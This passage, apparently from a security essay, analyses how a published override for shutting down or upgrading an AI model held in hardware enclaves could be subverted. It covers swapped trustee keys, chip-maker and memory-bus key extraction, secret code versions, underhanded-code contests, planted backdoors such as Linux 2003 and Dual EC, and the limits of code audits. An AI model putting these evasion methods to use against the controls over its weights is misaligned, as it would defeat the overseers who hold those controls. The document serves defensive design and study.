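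The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The team built eleven programs, including the Linux kernel and five Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible. Building them one after another took 82 minutes on an ordinary server and 94 minutes in enclaves, about 14% longer. A stricter sandbox raised this to 134 minutes, about 62% longer, though the paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 68%. Each enclave also took about 42 seconds to start. Some small programs compiled faster than usual, probably because the enclave keeps all its files in memory.

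A user of an attestable build has to trust the hardware maker (Amazon, in the prototype), the public image and the operators of the log, but not the build server or its staff. If the image contained a compiler like Thompson's, the certificate would be accurate but the binary would still be infected. The team therefore recommends making the first image with a reproducible build. Arko and Asad do this in Kettle, so a user can rebuild one image and then rely on its certificates for any number of programs. They have a product to promote, but its code is open source, so outsiders can test the claim.

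The team also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches a mathematical model for possible attacks. It found attacks when users skipped the checks and none when they performed them. But the model assumes that the enclave hardware works, and a forged chip signature could fake both the build certificate and the later report of what is running. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on chips from three vendors. If all three produce the same binary, a user needs only one of the vendors to be honest. A and B could do this, or they could ask several people to rebuild the code on ordinary computers, which avoids relying on any vendor's signature.

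### Trustee keys outside the measurement

According to Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2023), in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, the hardware measures an enclave's program and configuration when it creates the enclave. The measurement does not include anything the program later reads from a disk or over the network, unless the developers arrange to include it.

Programs have good reasons to read things later. The attestable-build prototype, for example, gives each sandbox a short-lived password for the repository, which nobody could write into a public image. But the same convenience can undo an override's safeguards. In the example so far, the keys of A and B are written into the code. Suppose that the developers put the trustees' public keys in a separate file, so that replacing a trustee does not require a new build. The measurement is then

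m = H(program)

where H is the hash function. The cloud company could replace the file with one containing five keys of its own. The program would be the one everyone had audited, m would be unchanged, and "3 of 5 trustees" would mean any three of the cloud company's keys.

A better measurement covers the rules as well:

m = H(program, configuration)

For the two-organisation system, the configuration has to include at least:

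- the public keys of A, B and each trustee
- the two thresholds and the 30-day period
- the source of the time, and the place where a missing party can answer a challenge
- any setting that turns on debugging or remote login
- the rule for changing any of these while the enclave runs

Writing all of this into the source is simplest. If the developers prefer a separate file, the program can read it once at startup, refuse later changes, and put the file's hash into the part of the signed report that programs may fill in. Arko and Asad use that field to attach a whole record of a build. The chip doesn't check the field's contents, so the audited program has to compute the hash itself. The relying party must then check both the program's measurement and the configuration's hash.

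A hash can confirm what a file contains only to someone who has the original. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a build certificate for private software. The certificate combines hashes of the source and the build configuration with the measurement of the result, which proves that some configuration with a given hash was used. If the trustees' keys were in that configuration, the hospital would know that nobody had changed them but not whose they were. To show whose they were, A and B would have to publish the list itself.

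The enclave can't publish a private key, but it can put the matching public key in its attestation report. Stored data is harder to protect because the cloud company controls the disk. If A and B replace a trustee and the enclave saves the new list, the company could restart the enclave with the old list, still properly encrypted, giving the dismissed trustee a vote again. The program needs a counter or a public log to identify the latest list.

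Even a complete measurement may include code that outsiders can't read. The blogger deeglaze wrote in *Transparency has value* that every cloud provider was putting its own firmware into customers' enclaves, and argued that providers must either publish the source or let customers supply their own firmware. If a provider does neither, A and B can tell that the firmware hasn't changed, but not what it does.

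### The chip maker's access

The chip maker does not appear in the enclave's source code but may be able to bypass everything in it. Arko and Asad list the maker, its signing keys and the chip's security firmware among the things users must trust.

If the maker certified a signing key that it had created on an ordinary computer, whoever held that key could sign a report with the expected measurement without running an enclave. A would then send its half of the secrets to an unprotected machine. The maker also writes the microcode, the built-in instructions that determine how the processor carries out each command. An altered version could weaken the enclave's protection without changing the enclave's code.

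This is much broader than the trustees' override path. It doesn't require B to stay silent or any votes to be cast, and its use would not appear in any log that A and B keep. Specialists know about it, but a hospital could read the entire source code without learning of it. If A and B describe the trustees in the hospital's contract, they should name the chip maker too.

The maker would probably need help, since it would have to get A's data sent to the wrong machine. Relying parties can also limit the damage. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest accepting only chips known to be in a particular data centre, rejecting faulty firmware versions, and having makers record their firmware and certificates in a public log. According to *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024), AMD and Intel have begun to publish the source code for some of this firmware. That helps with the firmware but not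 with the signing keys, which the makers have to keep secret.

Using three vendors helps less with protecting the weights than with checking the attestable build. The outputs compiled on three vendors' chips can be compared, but if all three chips hold a copy of the key to the weights, a thief needs to defeat only the weakest.

### Reading keys from the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that let someone other than the maker get a chip's signing key. In all three, the attacker places an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and its memory.

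WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads the signals between the processor and memory. It worked against SGX, Intel's older kind of enclave. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers built the equipment from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, alters the signals so that the processor accesses memory it should not. KU Leuven said its interposer cost under 50 euros and that the attack worked on both Intel and AMD servers and left no trace.

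Both teams worked with DDR4, an older type of memory. The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then extended their attack to DDR5, which current servers use. In *TEE.fail*, a conference poster on that work, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say their equipment also cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000.

TEE.fail exploits a weakness in how these servers encrypt memory. If the processor writes the same value to the same place twice, the encrypted result is the same, so an observer can recognise a repeated value without being able to read it. To sign something, the processor multiplies a fixed point on a mathematical curve by a fresh secret number. To save time, it first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then works through the secret number a few bits at a time, looking up one table entry for each group of bits. The observer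 records the encrypted entries as the processor writes them, then sees which one the processor fetches at each step.

With groups of 4 bits, the table has 2⁴ = 16 entries, so each lookup reveals 4 bits. A 256-bit number takes 256 ÷ 4 = 64 lookups. Once the observer knows that number, they can calculate the private key from the signature. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation to get an Intel attestation key.

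Researchers extracted a signing key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign reports for enclaves that did not exist, for both SGX and Intel's newer TDX. They also ran unprotected work on an Nvidia AI chip and passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer. On AMD's latest servers, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to hide encrypted memory from attackers.

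Neither Intel nor AMD disputes the results. Intel said of the first two attacks that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand someone with physical access. It pointed to an optional integrity mode on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and told relying parties to check how well a server is physically protected. Intel's announcement on the third attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), keeps the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because it, too, considers physical attacks out of scope.

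There may be no fix for existing machines. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption of current processors through a microcode update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some services have responded by checking that a server is in a known cloud data centre, or by accepting only particular chips.

These checks matter because a stolen key can be used anywhere. A thief who buys one suitable server and extracts its key at home can sign a report containing the measurement of A and B's enclave. If A accepts any genuine Intel chip, the thief never has to go near the server that runs the enclave, but if A accepts only the chips in one data centre, the thief has to get into that data centre.

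But the cloud company already has physical access to the server. Trask and colleagues' assumption that the chip maker and the cloud company don't collude is too weak, because a cloud company, or one dishonest technician, may be able to carry out the attack alone. The risk is greater if B hosts the server itself, since B has an obvious reason to want sole control of the model. The override's security therefore also depends on keeping the server at a guarded site that neither A nor B runs, since requiring three trustees' signatures does little to stop someone who can take the weights without them.

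### A second version for one victim

Even with sound hardware, the relying party has to decide which measurements to accept. Most will accept any that A and B have signed, so A and B could sign a second version for one victim, either by choice or under pressure.

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft describe an attack on an AI service that answers health questions. The provider, perhaps under orders from a local authority, sends one user's requests to an enclave running a special version of the code that copies every message to someone else. The provider signs this version as a security update. The chip reports the code's measurement accurately, the provider's signature is valid, and the user gets normal answers.

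The proposed remedy is a code transparency log. Before the provider can use a new version, it must register a signed statement containing the version's hash. The log service records the statement and returns a receipt. The user's software sends data only if the enclave presents a receipt that matches its measurement. The provider can then attack the user only by registering the special version in this log, which anyone may read. An auditor who checks the log will find the provider's signed statement for a version that nobody can account for.

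Receipts take little computation to check. The service hashes its entries in pairs, then pairs and hashes the results, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains, then signs it. A receipt contains the signed root and the few hashes needed to compute the root from one entry. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a receipt from a log with a million entries needs about 20 of them (2²⁰ is just over a million). The prototype could register 1,550 statements a second.

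But the log does not stop the attack. By the time an auditor finds the strange entry, the provider may have copied the hospital's patient records. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues accept this because cloud software often changes weekly and users can't review every urgent repair before it runs. They rely on deterrence, which works on a company with a reputation to lose but less well on one acting under a government's orders. The trustees' upgrade is rare enough that A and B can be stricter and require the new version to be in the log for the whole waiting period.

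An auditor also needs more than the hash. If the provider keeps the source to itself, the auditor can see that a strange version exists but not what it does. The log can reject any version unless the provider has deposited the relevant files somewhere outside the provider's control. The log's operator could also cheat by showing the hospital one list and everyone else another. The hospital's signed receipt then wouldn't match the public list, and comparing the two would prove the fraud. Hugenroth and colleagues assume that independent witnesses make such comparisons constantly.

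An old version of the code can be as dangerous as a secret one. Suppose that A and B repair the code that lets one trustee sign three times. The cloud company could start the faulty version again, and its measurement and receipt would both be genuine. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues therefore describe receipts that also show that a version was still the latest at a recent date. If the hospital's software accepts only receipts less than a day old, the cloud company can use the faulty version for at most a day after the repair.

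Like the measurement, a log entry that contains only the program's hash will match both an enclave with the real trustees' keys and one with the cloud company's five keys. An auditor could not find the second enclave by reading the log, because it would add no entry. Each entry also needs the configuration's hash, and the hospital's software has to check both hashes.

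## How published code can hide what it does

When both hashes match, the hospital knows exactly which program and settings it is dealing with, but it still depends on somebody having understood the source. A programmer who wants to mislead reviewers can make the source hard to understand by writing underhanded code. Linus Åkesson once won a contest for writing such code, in which the ideal entry is a deniable backdoor. He writes in *Faking Fissile Material* that the program has to pass a code review, and that its author has to be able to explain the hidden behaviour away as a bug.

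This threatens the main reason for treating a disclosed override differently from a backdoor, which is that people who have read about the override know what it does. Let D be the set of situations in which the trustees can upgrade the model according to the manual, and W the set in which the code really lets someone do it. If the programmers have done their job, W = D. If W is larger, the difference is

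W \ D

which means everything in W that is not in D. A and B may have described D with perfect honesty, and the hospital may have agreed to all of it, but nobody has disclosed or agreed to the rest. On Thomas and Francillon's definition, the rest is a backdoor for everyone who believes the manual, even though the override around it is not. Attestation can't reveal the difference.

### Why an override makes good cover

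In the two-organisation system, the upgrade path already includes a routine that gives another enclave the key to the weights, and everybody knows why it is there. To create a backdoor, a dishonest programmer only has to make the trigger looser than the manual describes, which may take a change to a single line. Without the upgrade path, the programmer would have to add every part of the backdoor, and the routine that shares the key would be hard to explain.

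An honest programmer could make any of the mistakes in this table by accident:

| What the manual promises | What the code might accept |
|---|---|
| Three different trustees have signed | One trustee has signed three times |
| Every signature is valid | The check failed with an error, which the code took for a yes |
| The signers are trustees now | The signers were trustees once |
| B has been silent for 30 days | A clock that someone can move forward shows 30 days |
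| The trustees have read the new code | The new code loads another file after they approve it |

Reviewers who focus on whether the trustees *should* have the override may forget to check whether anyone else has it too. But a careful auditor will probably read the override code first, so a clumsy trick there is likely to be caught. Hiding a trigger there takes a programmer who can write one that survives close reading, and contests have shown that some programmers can do this.

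### Faking a nuclear warhead

Scott Craver, a professor at Binghamton University, organises the Underhanded C Contest, which asks for innocent-looking programs in the programming language C. In 2015 he worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. NTI's announcement, *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, explains that the theme came from real concerns about arms control.

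*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) describes the contest's task. Two imaginary countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads, and each wants proof that the other is not handing over fakes. A radiation scan would provide that proof but also reveal secrets about the weapon's design, so they agree to use a program that compares each scan with a reference scan and outputs only yes or no. A and B have much the same problem, since they too rely on a program to enforce rules on something they can't inspect.

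Contestants had to write the comparison so that it generally worked properly but returned yes for a fake under special conditions. These had to be conditions that the host country could create and that were unlikely to arise by chance. Programs scored higher if they were short and readable, and if their flaws could pass for honest mistakes.

The judges received more than 40 entries. About a third made the calculation produce an undefined value, which the last step then treated as a match. Few of these impressed the judges, because many left out a safety check that C programmers look for, or assumed that the host could tamper with the scan data. One entrant left out a single letter, which replaced a test for infinite values with a trigonometric function. Another copied the data into a needlessly elaborate structure, which the judges found suspicious in itself.

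Åkesson's winning program was about 60 lines long. Two parts of it used different formats for storing numbers, though each part looked normal by itself. As a result, the comparison ignored half of the scan and greatly shrank the differences in the other half. A country could remove most of the fissile material and add something else that showed up only in the ignored half. The judges liked that the trick required no tampering with the computer and that a reader who missed the mismatch would find nothing else unusual.

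Other entries did require tampering, for example with the computer's clock. Inspection experts told the judges that they could not entirely rule out such tampering, because the host country would have physical custody of the machines. The cloud company has physical custody of A and B's server, so reviewers of the override should also ask what the code does when the clock or anything else it relies on does not work as expected.

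### Upgrade rules that leave one person in charge

The Underhanded Solidity Contest is a similar competition for Solidity, a language for writing Ethereum contracts. Its 2020 theme was upgrades. In *The Underhanded Solidity Contest is back!*, Heintel (2020) asked for an upgrade mechanism that seemed to limit what any one account could do but secretly left a single account in control.

*Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020) reports 16 qualifying entries. Robert Forster's winning entry let the owner propose new code that was supposed to take effect a month later. Invisible characters made the screen show the month and day in a different order from the one the compiler read, so the upgrade took effect much sooner than a reader would expect. Jaime Iglesias's second-placed entry let an administrator upgrade the contract only with its owner's consent. But the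 contract stored this consent in the same place as a certain account's token balance, so the administrator could fake the consent by sending that account some tokens. The fifth-placed entry mishandled an error from the routine that checked signatures, which let anyone create an unlimited number of accepted votes.

The 30-day upgrade depends on a delay, evidence about an absent party, and valid signatures. The contestants faked a delay, a party's consent, and a vote in code that anyone could read.

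Heintel (2022), in *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2022*, reports 19 submissions to that year's contest, which was about exchanges that look fair. The winner, Tynan Richards, hid his flaw in an openly described administrator's power to raise the exchange's fee. The administrator was supposed to give seven days' notice, so that customers had time to withdraw their money. But the program carried out two steps in an unexpected order, so the new fee applied at once. Since the fee had no upper limit, the administrator could take everything.

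None of the judges found this without reading Richards's explanation, even though Solidity's documentation covers the behaviour he relied on. They did find seven less serious weaknesses, and customers might have thought a review listing them was very thorough. Duncan Townsend, one of the judges, wrote that the flaw would have been caught by a good test or by a fuzzer, which runs a program on many generated inputs.

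These judges knew that somebody was trying to trick them, whereas most reviewers have no such warning. The contests are therefore strong evidence that published code *can* deceive experts, but they cannot show how often it does. Suppose that someone has rigged a share q of all overrides, and that reviewers miss a share m of the rigged ones. The share that is rigged and goes unnoticed is

q × m

The contests give only rough evidence about m, because the organisers describe mainly the best entries. They can't be used to estimate q, because every contestant was asked to cheat. For an override that protects a valuable model, q could be much higher than for ordinary software, because a successful cheat would gain much more.

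### Two lines in Linux

In November 2003 somebody tried the same kind of trick on Linux, the operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Its developers kept the main source code in a system called BitKeeper and a copy in another, CVS, for people who disliked BitKeeper. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* describes how an intruder apparently broke into the CVS server and changed the copy.

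The intruder added two lines that seemed to reject an improper request. One of them contained a single equals sign where a comparison needs two, so it made the user the administrator instead of checking whether the user was the administrator. It looked like a typing mistake, but InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) argues that it was clearly intentional, because that part of Linux had no reason to deal with users' identities.

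Larry McVoy noticed the change on 5 November because it had no link to a record of approval, but he didn't see what was wrong with the code. A second reader worked out what it was for and pointed it out. Ladd (2003), in *Re: BK2CVS problem*, a message to the developers' mailing list, quotes McVoy's reply: "Good eyes, I missed that." Jones, in *Thwarted Linux backdoor*, thought the change was a good example of what examiners of voting-machine code must be ready to catch.

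A and B can copy this defence by requiring a signed approval for every source change. That would stop an outsider who breaks into a server, but not a dishonest developer whose changes are approved normally. It also wouldn't cover files that exist only in a release archive, as in the XZ Utils attack.

### An emergency stop that nobody questioned

Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency payments come from, lets holders of its TORN tokens vote on changes to its code. On 20 May 2023 they approved an upgrade that was supposedly the same as one they had approved before. According to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023), the proposer had added a function and used it after the vote to award themselves 1.2 million votes, enough to control the system.

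*SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on organisations that govern themselves through blockchain votes, explains that the extra function let the proposal's code destroy itself. The attacker then put malicious code in its place. The function was called "emergencyStop", according to the security researcher samczsun, quoted in Unchained. A voter who noticed it could easily have taken it for a safety feature.

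Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* points out that, strictly speaking, the voters never approved the code that was used to rob them, because the attacker swapped it in afterwards. So they didn't simply misread the code in front of them. But the code they approved included the means to make the swap, and anyone who compared the new proposal with the old one could have found the difference.

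The attacker later proposed to give control back, and the holders accepted on 26 May. By then the attacker had stolen more than $1 million, according to Fortune (2023). A thief who targeted A and B might not offer to return control.

Feichtinger and colleagues see a general weakness here, since nothing guarantees that a proposal's description matches its code. They give another example from April 2022, when an attacker submitted a proposal described as a donation to Ukraine from Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project. The code took the project's assets. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion for the length of one transaction, used it to get a two-thirds majority, and carried out the proposal immediately through an emergency function. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Most people might soon have noticed that the description was false, but the emergency function left them no time to check it.

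Accurate descriptions are also rare. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (*Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, 2024) collected data on 16,427 organisations of this kind. Only 34% of the proposals they analysed described what the code would do, and fewer than 30% of those descriptions were complete, so about one proposal in ten fully explained its code. Most of the other proposers were probably careless rather than dishonest. But when vague descriptions are normal, a vague description of a malicious proposal is unlikely to raise suspicion.

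### Public constants with a secret behind them

A careful enough reader could have found something wrong in all these cases. In other cases, the code contains no clue, because what matters is a secret that someone outside the program knows.

The best-known example is Dual EC DRBG (Dual EC), a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST published as a standard in 2006. Devices use such generators to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The specification of Dual EC was public, including two constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a whole number gives another point on the curve.

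Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explain the problem. At each step the generator has a secret number, s. It calculates the point sQ and outputs most of that point's first coordinate. It then calculates sP, whose first coordinate becomes the next secret number. Suppose that someone knows the number d for which P = dQ. With enough of the output, they can recover sQ by trying the possible values of the missing part. Multiplying it by d gives

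d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This reveals the next secret number, and therefore all the generator's later output. As far as anyone publicly knows, nobody can calculate d from P and Q alone. But whoever chose the constants could have picked d first and worked out matching points from it, and nobody could tell by looking at the points.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013 a New York Times article based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had designed the generator to be breakable. NIST then withdrew its recommendation.

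Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment, had used Dual EC since 2008 in ScreenOS, the operating system of some of its devices. After the news in 2013, Juniper said that ScreenOS was safe because it used its own Q and passed the output through a second generator. But Juniper has never shown how it chose its Q, so nobody outside the company can rule out that someone knew the matching d. The second generator never ran in the default configuration, because another routine changed a counter and made the program skip it. Several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug there missed it, as did the laboratory that certified the product. Checkoway and colleagues don't claim to know why this code was written, but as far as they know, Juniper's own engineers wrote it.

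In 2012, someone who had gained access to Juniper's source code replaced the Q in it with a different one. Juniper unknowingly shipped the new constant in official releases until December 2015. During that time, anyone who knew the matching d could decrypt private connections to the affected devices. Checkoway and colleagues showed this by putting their own Q into a Juniper device and decrypting its traffic.

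This is the clearest real example of an existing access mechanism serving as cover. Whatever Juniper had intended, ScreenOS already contained something that worked like police access, with d as the key. The intruder only had to change which key worked, which took little more than replacing one constant and the value used to test it. The output still looked random. Checkoway and colleagues note that adding such access to a program without any would usually take extensive changes, which people are more likely to notice.

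The ScreenOS source was not public, so outsiders had less chance of noticing the change than A and B's reviewers would. Even if it had been public, they would have seen only one unexplained number replace another. Attestation wouldn't have exposed the change either, because Juniper itself released the altered version, so its measurement would have been the official one.

### The mechanism and whatever controls it

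Dual EC shows that publishing a mechanism in full may not reveal everything that controls it. In the two-organisation system, the mechanism is the rule that three of five trustees must sign. The private keys control it, but the source contains only the matching public keys, which look like long random numbers.

Suppose an engineer at A created all five pairs of keys, gave one to each trustee and kept copies. The engineer could then act as any three trustees. The rule would be correct, the manual would name the right people, and the measurement would match. No audit of the code could find the problem, because the code would have no fault.

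The remedy for a constant like Q is to calculate it from something public, such as the hash of a well-known sentence, by a method that leaves the designer no room to choose. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and see that nobody could have picked d first. This doesn't work for a trustee's key, which is useless unless someone knows the secret. Each trustee should therefore create their own key on their own device, preferably with witnesses. A trustee who signs a fresh message in public proves that they have the key, but not that nobody else does.

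Ma and colleagues found a simpler form of the problem in more than 600 of the organisations they studied. Anyone could see the privileged functions in these organisations' code, but the researchers could not identify who controlled those functions.

Full disclosure by A and B would have to include the rule, each constant and how they chose it, who created and holds each key, and every part that someone can replace later. Code reviewers can check the rule and look for replaceable parts, but they have to rely on records and witnesses for the history of the keys.

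### Less room for tricks

Someone who trusts disclosure could reply that contestants choose languages full of traps, whereas A and B can choose one with very few. Many of the winning tricks do depend on quirks of the language. Åkesson's would fail in a language that requires different files to agree on how they store numbers, and Richards's would fail in one with a fixed and obvious order of steps. After the 2020 contest, the judge Christian Reitwiessner, then one of Solidity's leaders, wrote that the language could block Forster's invisible characters. Wheeler, who proposed the compiler test, also recommends in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) that reviewers reformat source code with a program before they read it, which defeats tricks based on misleading formatting.

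The organisers of both contests reward short code because it leaves less room to hide things. Checkoway and colleagues say a reader should be able to understand each part of a cryptographic program by looking at that part alone. Juniper's code could not be understood this way because a distant routine could change the counter.

The low turnout at the 2024 Underhanded Solidity Contest is weak evidence that the tricks for hiding what code does have run out. The contest attracted only eight entries, four of them valid, and had a single winner (Mehta, 2024, *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest 2024*). One judge thought the low number reflected a more mature compiler. Another suggested that the feature contestants had to use was so restricted that it left few opportunities for tampering. But the feature was also new and awkward to program, which put people off, and a third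 judge, Hadrien Croubois, wondered whether developers had censored themselves. Someone with a really good trick might prefer not to publish it.

The reply works best for the shutdown path. In a language made only for approval rules, it could be a single line, such as "stop if at least three different people on this list have signed this order". The line would not depend on a clock that someone could falsify or a file loaded later, and a hospital administrator could read it. An expert would still need to examine the program that interprets the line and the library that checks the signatures, since the unlimited votes in the 2020 contest came from mishandling such a library's errors. But many projects could share both, which would give more people a reason to examine them.

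The upgrade rule could be just as readable and still not reveal what the replacement program will do. One entry in the 2020 contest earned an honourable mention for making the point that a contract's advertised audits are worthless unless somebody checks every upgrade. A and B could at least require every replacement to state its approval rules in the same simple language. The trustees could then compare the old and new rules line by line before signing, but experts would still need to examine the rest of the program.

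## How much a public audit can find

Suppose that experts do examine the whole program, and A and B then announce that independent reviewers found no way around the published rules. A hospital could take this to mean any of the following:

- The reviewers found no unlisted path.
- If an unlisted path existed, the reviewers would probably have found it.
- No unlisted path exists.

An unlisted path is a way to trigger a shutdown or an upgrade that the manual doesn't describe, such as one trustee signing three times. The announcement supports only the claim that the reviewers found no such path, which would be true even if they had searched only briefly. Before A and B can say that reviewers would *probably* have found one, they need to know how often similar reviewers find similar flaws. Researchers measure this by planting flaws in a program, or by choosing one whose flaws they already know,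 and counting how many the reviewers find. Showing that no unlisted path exists requires a mathematical proof. Even then, the conclusion holds only for the exact property proved, and only if the real machine behaves like the one in the proof.

### Flaws that the experimenters knew about

Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, turned such an experiment into a class exercise. *Hack-a-vote* (2008), a news article about one of the later classes, describes how teams of students first pose as dishonest programmers at a voting machine company and make subtle changes to its software, then audit one another's work.

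In the 2003 class, students worked in pairs on a voting program of about 2,000 lines. Each pair spent two weeks planting flaws in it and then had one week to audit the versions that two other pairs had rigged. They were not allowed to compare those versions with the original, so they had to rely on their memory of it.

Two pairs of students audited each version. Both pairs found about two-thirds of the planted flaws, and at least one pair found each of the remaining flaws except one. All four students missed a start-up option that disrupted a voting terminal's connection to the console that checked voters' PINs.

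Some students noticed suspicious code without working out what it did. One planted flaw made the program treat two candidates as the same person if one's name began with the other's full name, so one received both candidates' votes. Someone reading the trustees' code might similarly notice an odd way of comparing keys without realising that it lets one trustee count as three.

Several pairs also designed their flaws to escape testing. One flaw became active only after a certain number of votes, and another only on terminals numbered above two, because testers would probably set up no more than two. A third let in anyone who typed a PIN longer than nine digits. The console replied with an error message, but the terminal read only the number at the start, which was the code for a valid PIN.

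The students had some advantages over real auditors. They already knew the original program, which was short and clearly written, and nobody could disguise a change by rewriting a large part of it. But they were not professionals and had other classes that week. By 2008 Wallach had seen more classes do the exercise, and said that students often, but not always, found the flaws.

Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner tested reviewers on a much smaller piece of code in 2007. Yee had written Pvote, a voting program meant to be as easy to verify as possible, and the two then deliberately added a bug to it. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reprints Wagner's description. The reviewers knew that a particular 100-line region contained at least one bug. They had a document that argued in detail why the original program was secure, and they could ask its authors questions. Yee warned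 them to treat the authors as adversaries who might lie, but promised truthful answers about anything the reviewers could check for themselves, such as how the programming language worked.

The bug would go undetected in the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals. Wagner doesn't reveal in his post what the bug was or whether the reviewers found it, because he wanted readers to try to find it themselves.

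A and B could copy the method by giving reviewers a version of the code in which someone has secretly loosened the trustees' rules and counting how many notice. If most reviewers miss the planted flaw, A and B should expect them to miss a real one. If most find it, the result is less informative, because an attacker may be better at hiding flaws than whoever planted this one. Reviewers of the real code also don't know whether it contains a flaw, let alone which 100 lines to read.

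Researchers once hired 30 web developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and none of them found all seven. The more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a reviewer who never raises a false alarm may be reporting only the obvious vulnerabilities.

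Reviewers are also more likely to notice a weakness if they can picture an attack. In an online experiment with 146 participants, most of them software developers, people were much better at noticing missing input checks when the code suggested a familiar attack. Asking them to look again for this weakness helped somewhat, but many still missed it when no familiar attack came to mind. A and B could therefore give reviewers a list of attacks to try, such as "one trustee signs three times" or "the cloud company moves the clock forward". Some reviewers should start without the list, because it could keep them from looking for other attacks.

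All these programs were tiny. In California's 2007 review of voting systems, Blaze, who had shown how to defeat Clipper's access field, led a team that had less than two months to examine over 800,000 lines of code. Reading all of it would have meant reading about 100,000 lines a week. The trustees' rules might take only a few hundred lines, but if the enclave also contains an operating system, a full audit would have to cover millions.

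Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 comments from everyday code review in two large open-source projects, the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. Reviewers had raised concerns about 35 of 40 types of coding weakness. But the comments can't show how often reviewers miss something, because nobody comments on a weakness they don't notice.

The people in these studies worked without today's AI tools, so a reviewer who has them might find more. But the studies do show that a careful reader can miss a flaw in a short program, even after being warned that it is there.

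### Ten reviewers with the same blind spot

The obvious remedy is to ask more people, which is one of the attractions of publishing the code. Suppose that each reviewer has a 0.3 probability of finding a particular flaw, and that the reviewers work independently. The probability that all ten miss it is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8%

This seems reassuring, but it assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 20% of flaws are invisible to everyone, perhaps because they depend on a feature of the language that none of the reviewers knows. For the average to remain 0.3, each reviewer must find the other flaws with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. The probability that all ten miss a flaw is then

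0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625¹⁰ ≈ 21%

A single reviewer does equally well in both cases, so testing reviewers one at a time would not reveal the difference. It appears only as more people join:

| Number of reviewers | All miss it, if every flaw is equally visible | All miss it, if 20% of flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 20% |

The last column never falls below 20%, however many reviewers A and B add. The numbers are invented, but reviewers do share blind spots. For example, none of the judges of the 2022 Solidity contest found the winning trick.

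The difference affects how much a clean audit should reassure the hospital. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has rigged the override. If ten reviewers miss 2.8% of flaws, a clean report reduces that chance to

(0.1 × 0.028) ÷ (0.1 × 0.028 + 0.9) ≈ 0.3%

If reviewers with a shared blind spot miss 21%, it falls only to about 2.3%. That is still well below 10%, but more than seven times the figure for reviewers without one.

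A and B can roughly estimate how many flaws remain by comparing what different reviewers found. If one reviewer finds 6 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, the second has found two-thirds of the first one's flaws. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all flaws, there are about 8 ÷ ⅔ = 12 in total. Together the two have found 6 + 8 − 4 = 10, so about two are left. But an invisible flaw appears on neither list, so the estimate leaves it out. If the lists overlap almost completely, the reviewers may have found nearly everything, or they may just be good at finding the same things.

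It is therefore better to choose reviewers with different skills than to keep adding similar ones. One could know the programming language well, another could specialise in clocks and networks, and a third could examine the compiled binary without looking at the source. A and B should also publish who examined which files and for how long, because a public repository might have thousands of visitors without any of them opening the file that checks signatures.

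For the same reason, the length of time code has been public is weak evidence that its flaws have been found. In 2003, people found several more security holes in Sendmail, an email delivery program that had been in use for nearly 20 years with its source open to anyone.

People have caught some planted backdoors much faster. Attackers added backdoors to PHP in 2021 and to releases of two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD in 2010 and vsFTPd in 2011. People found all three within days, but *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) attributes this to luck and manual review.

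### Programs that search for backdoors

Software can do part of this search automatically. ROSA, which Kokkonis and colleagues built, looks for inputs that make a program behave differently from how it behaves with similar inputs. It uses a fuzzer and works as follows:

1. The fuzzer runs the program on many generated inputs for about a minute. ROSA records the route that each input takes through the code and the kinds of request that the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program.
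2. The fuzzer then continues for hours. For each new input, ROSA looks up the recorded input that took the most similar route.
3. If the program made different kinds of request for these two inputs, ROSA reports the new one and a person checks it.

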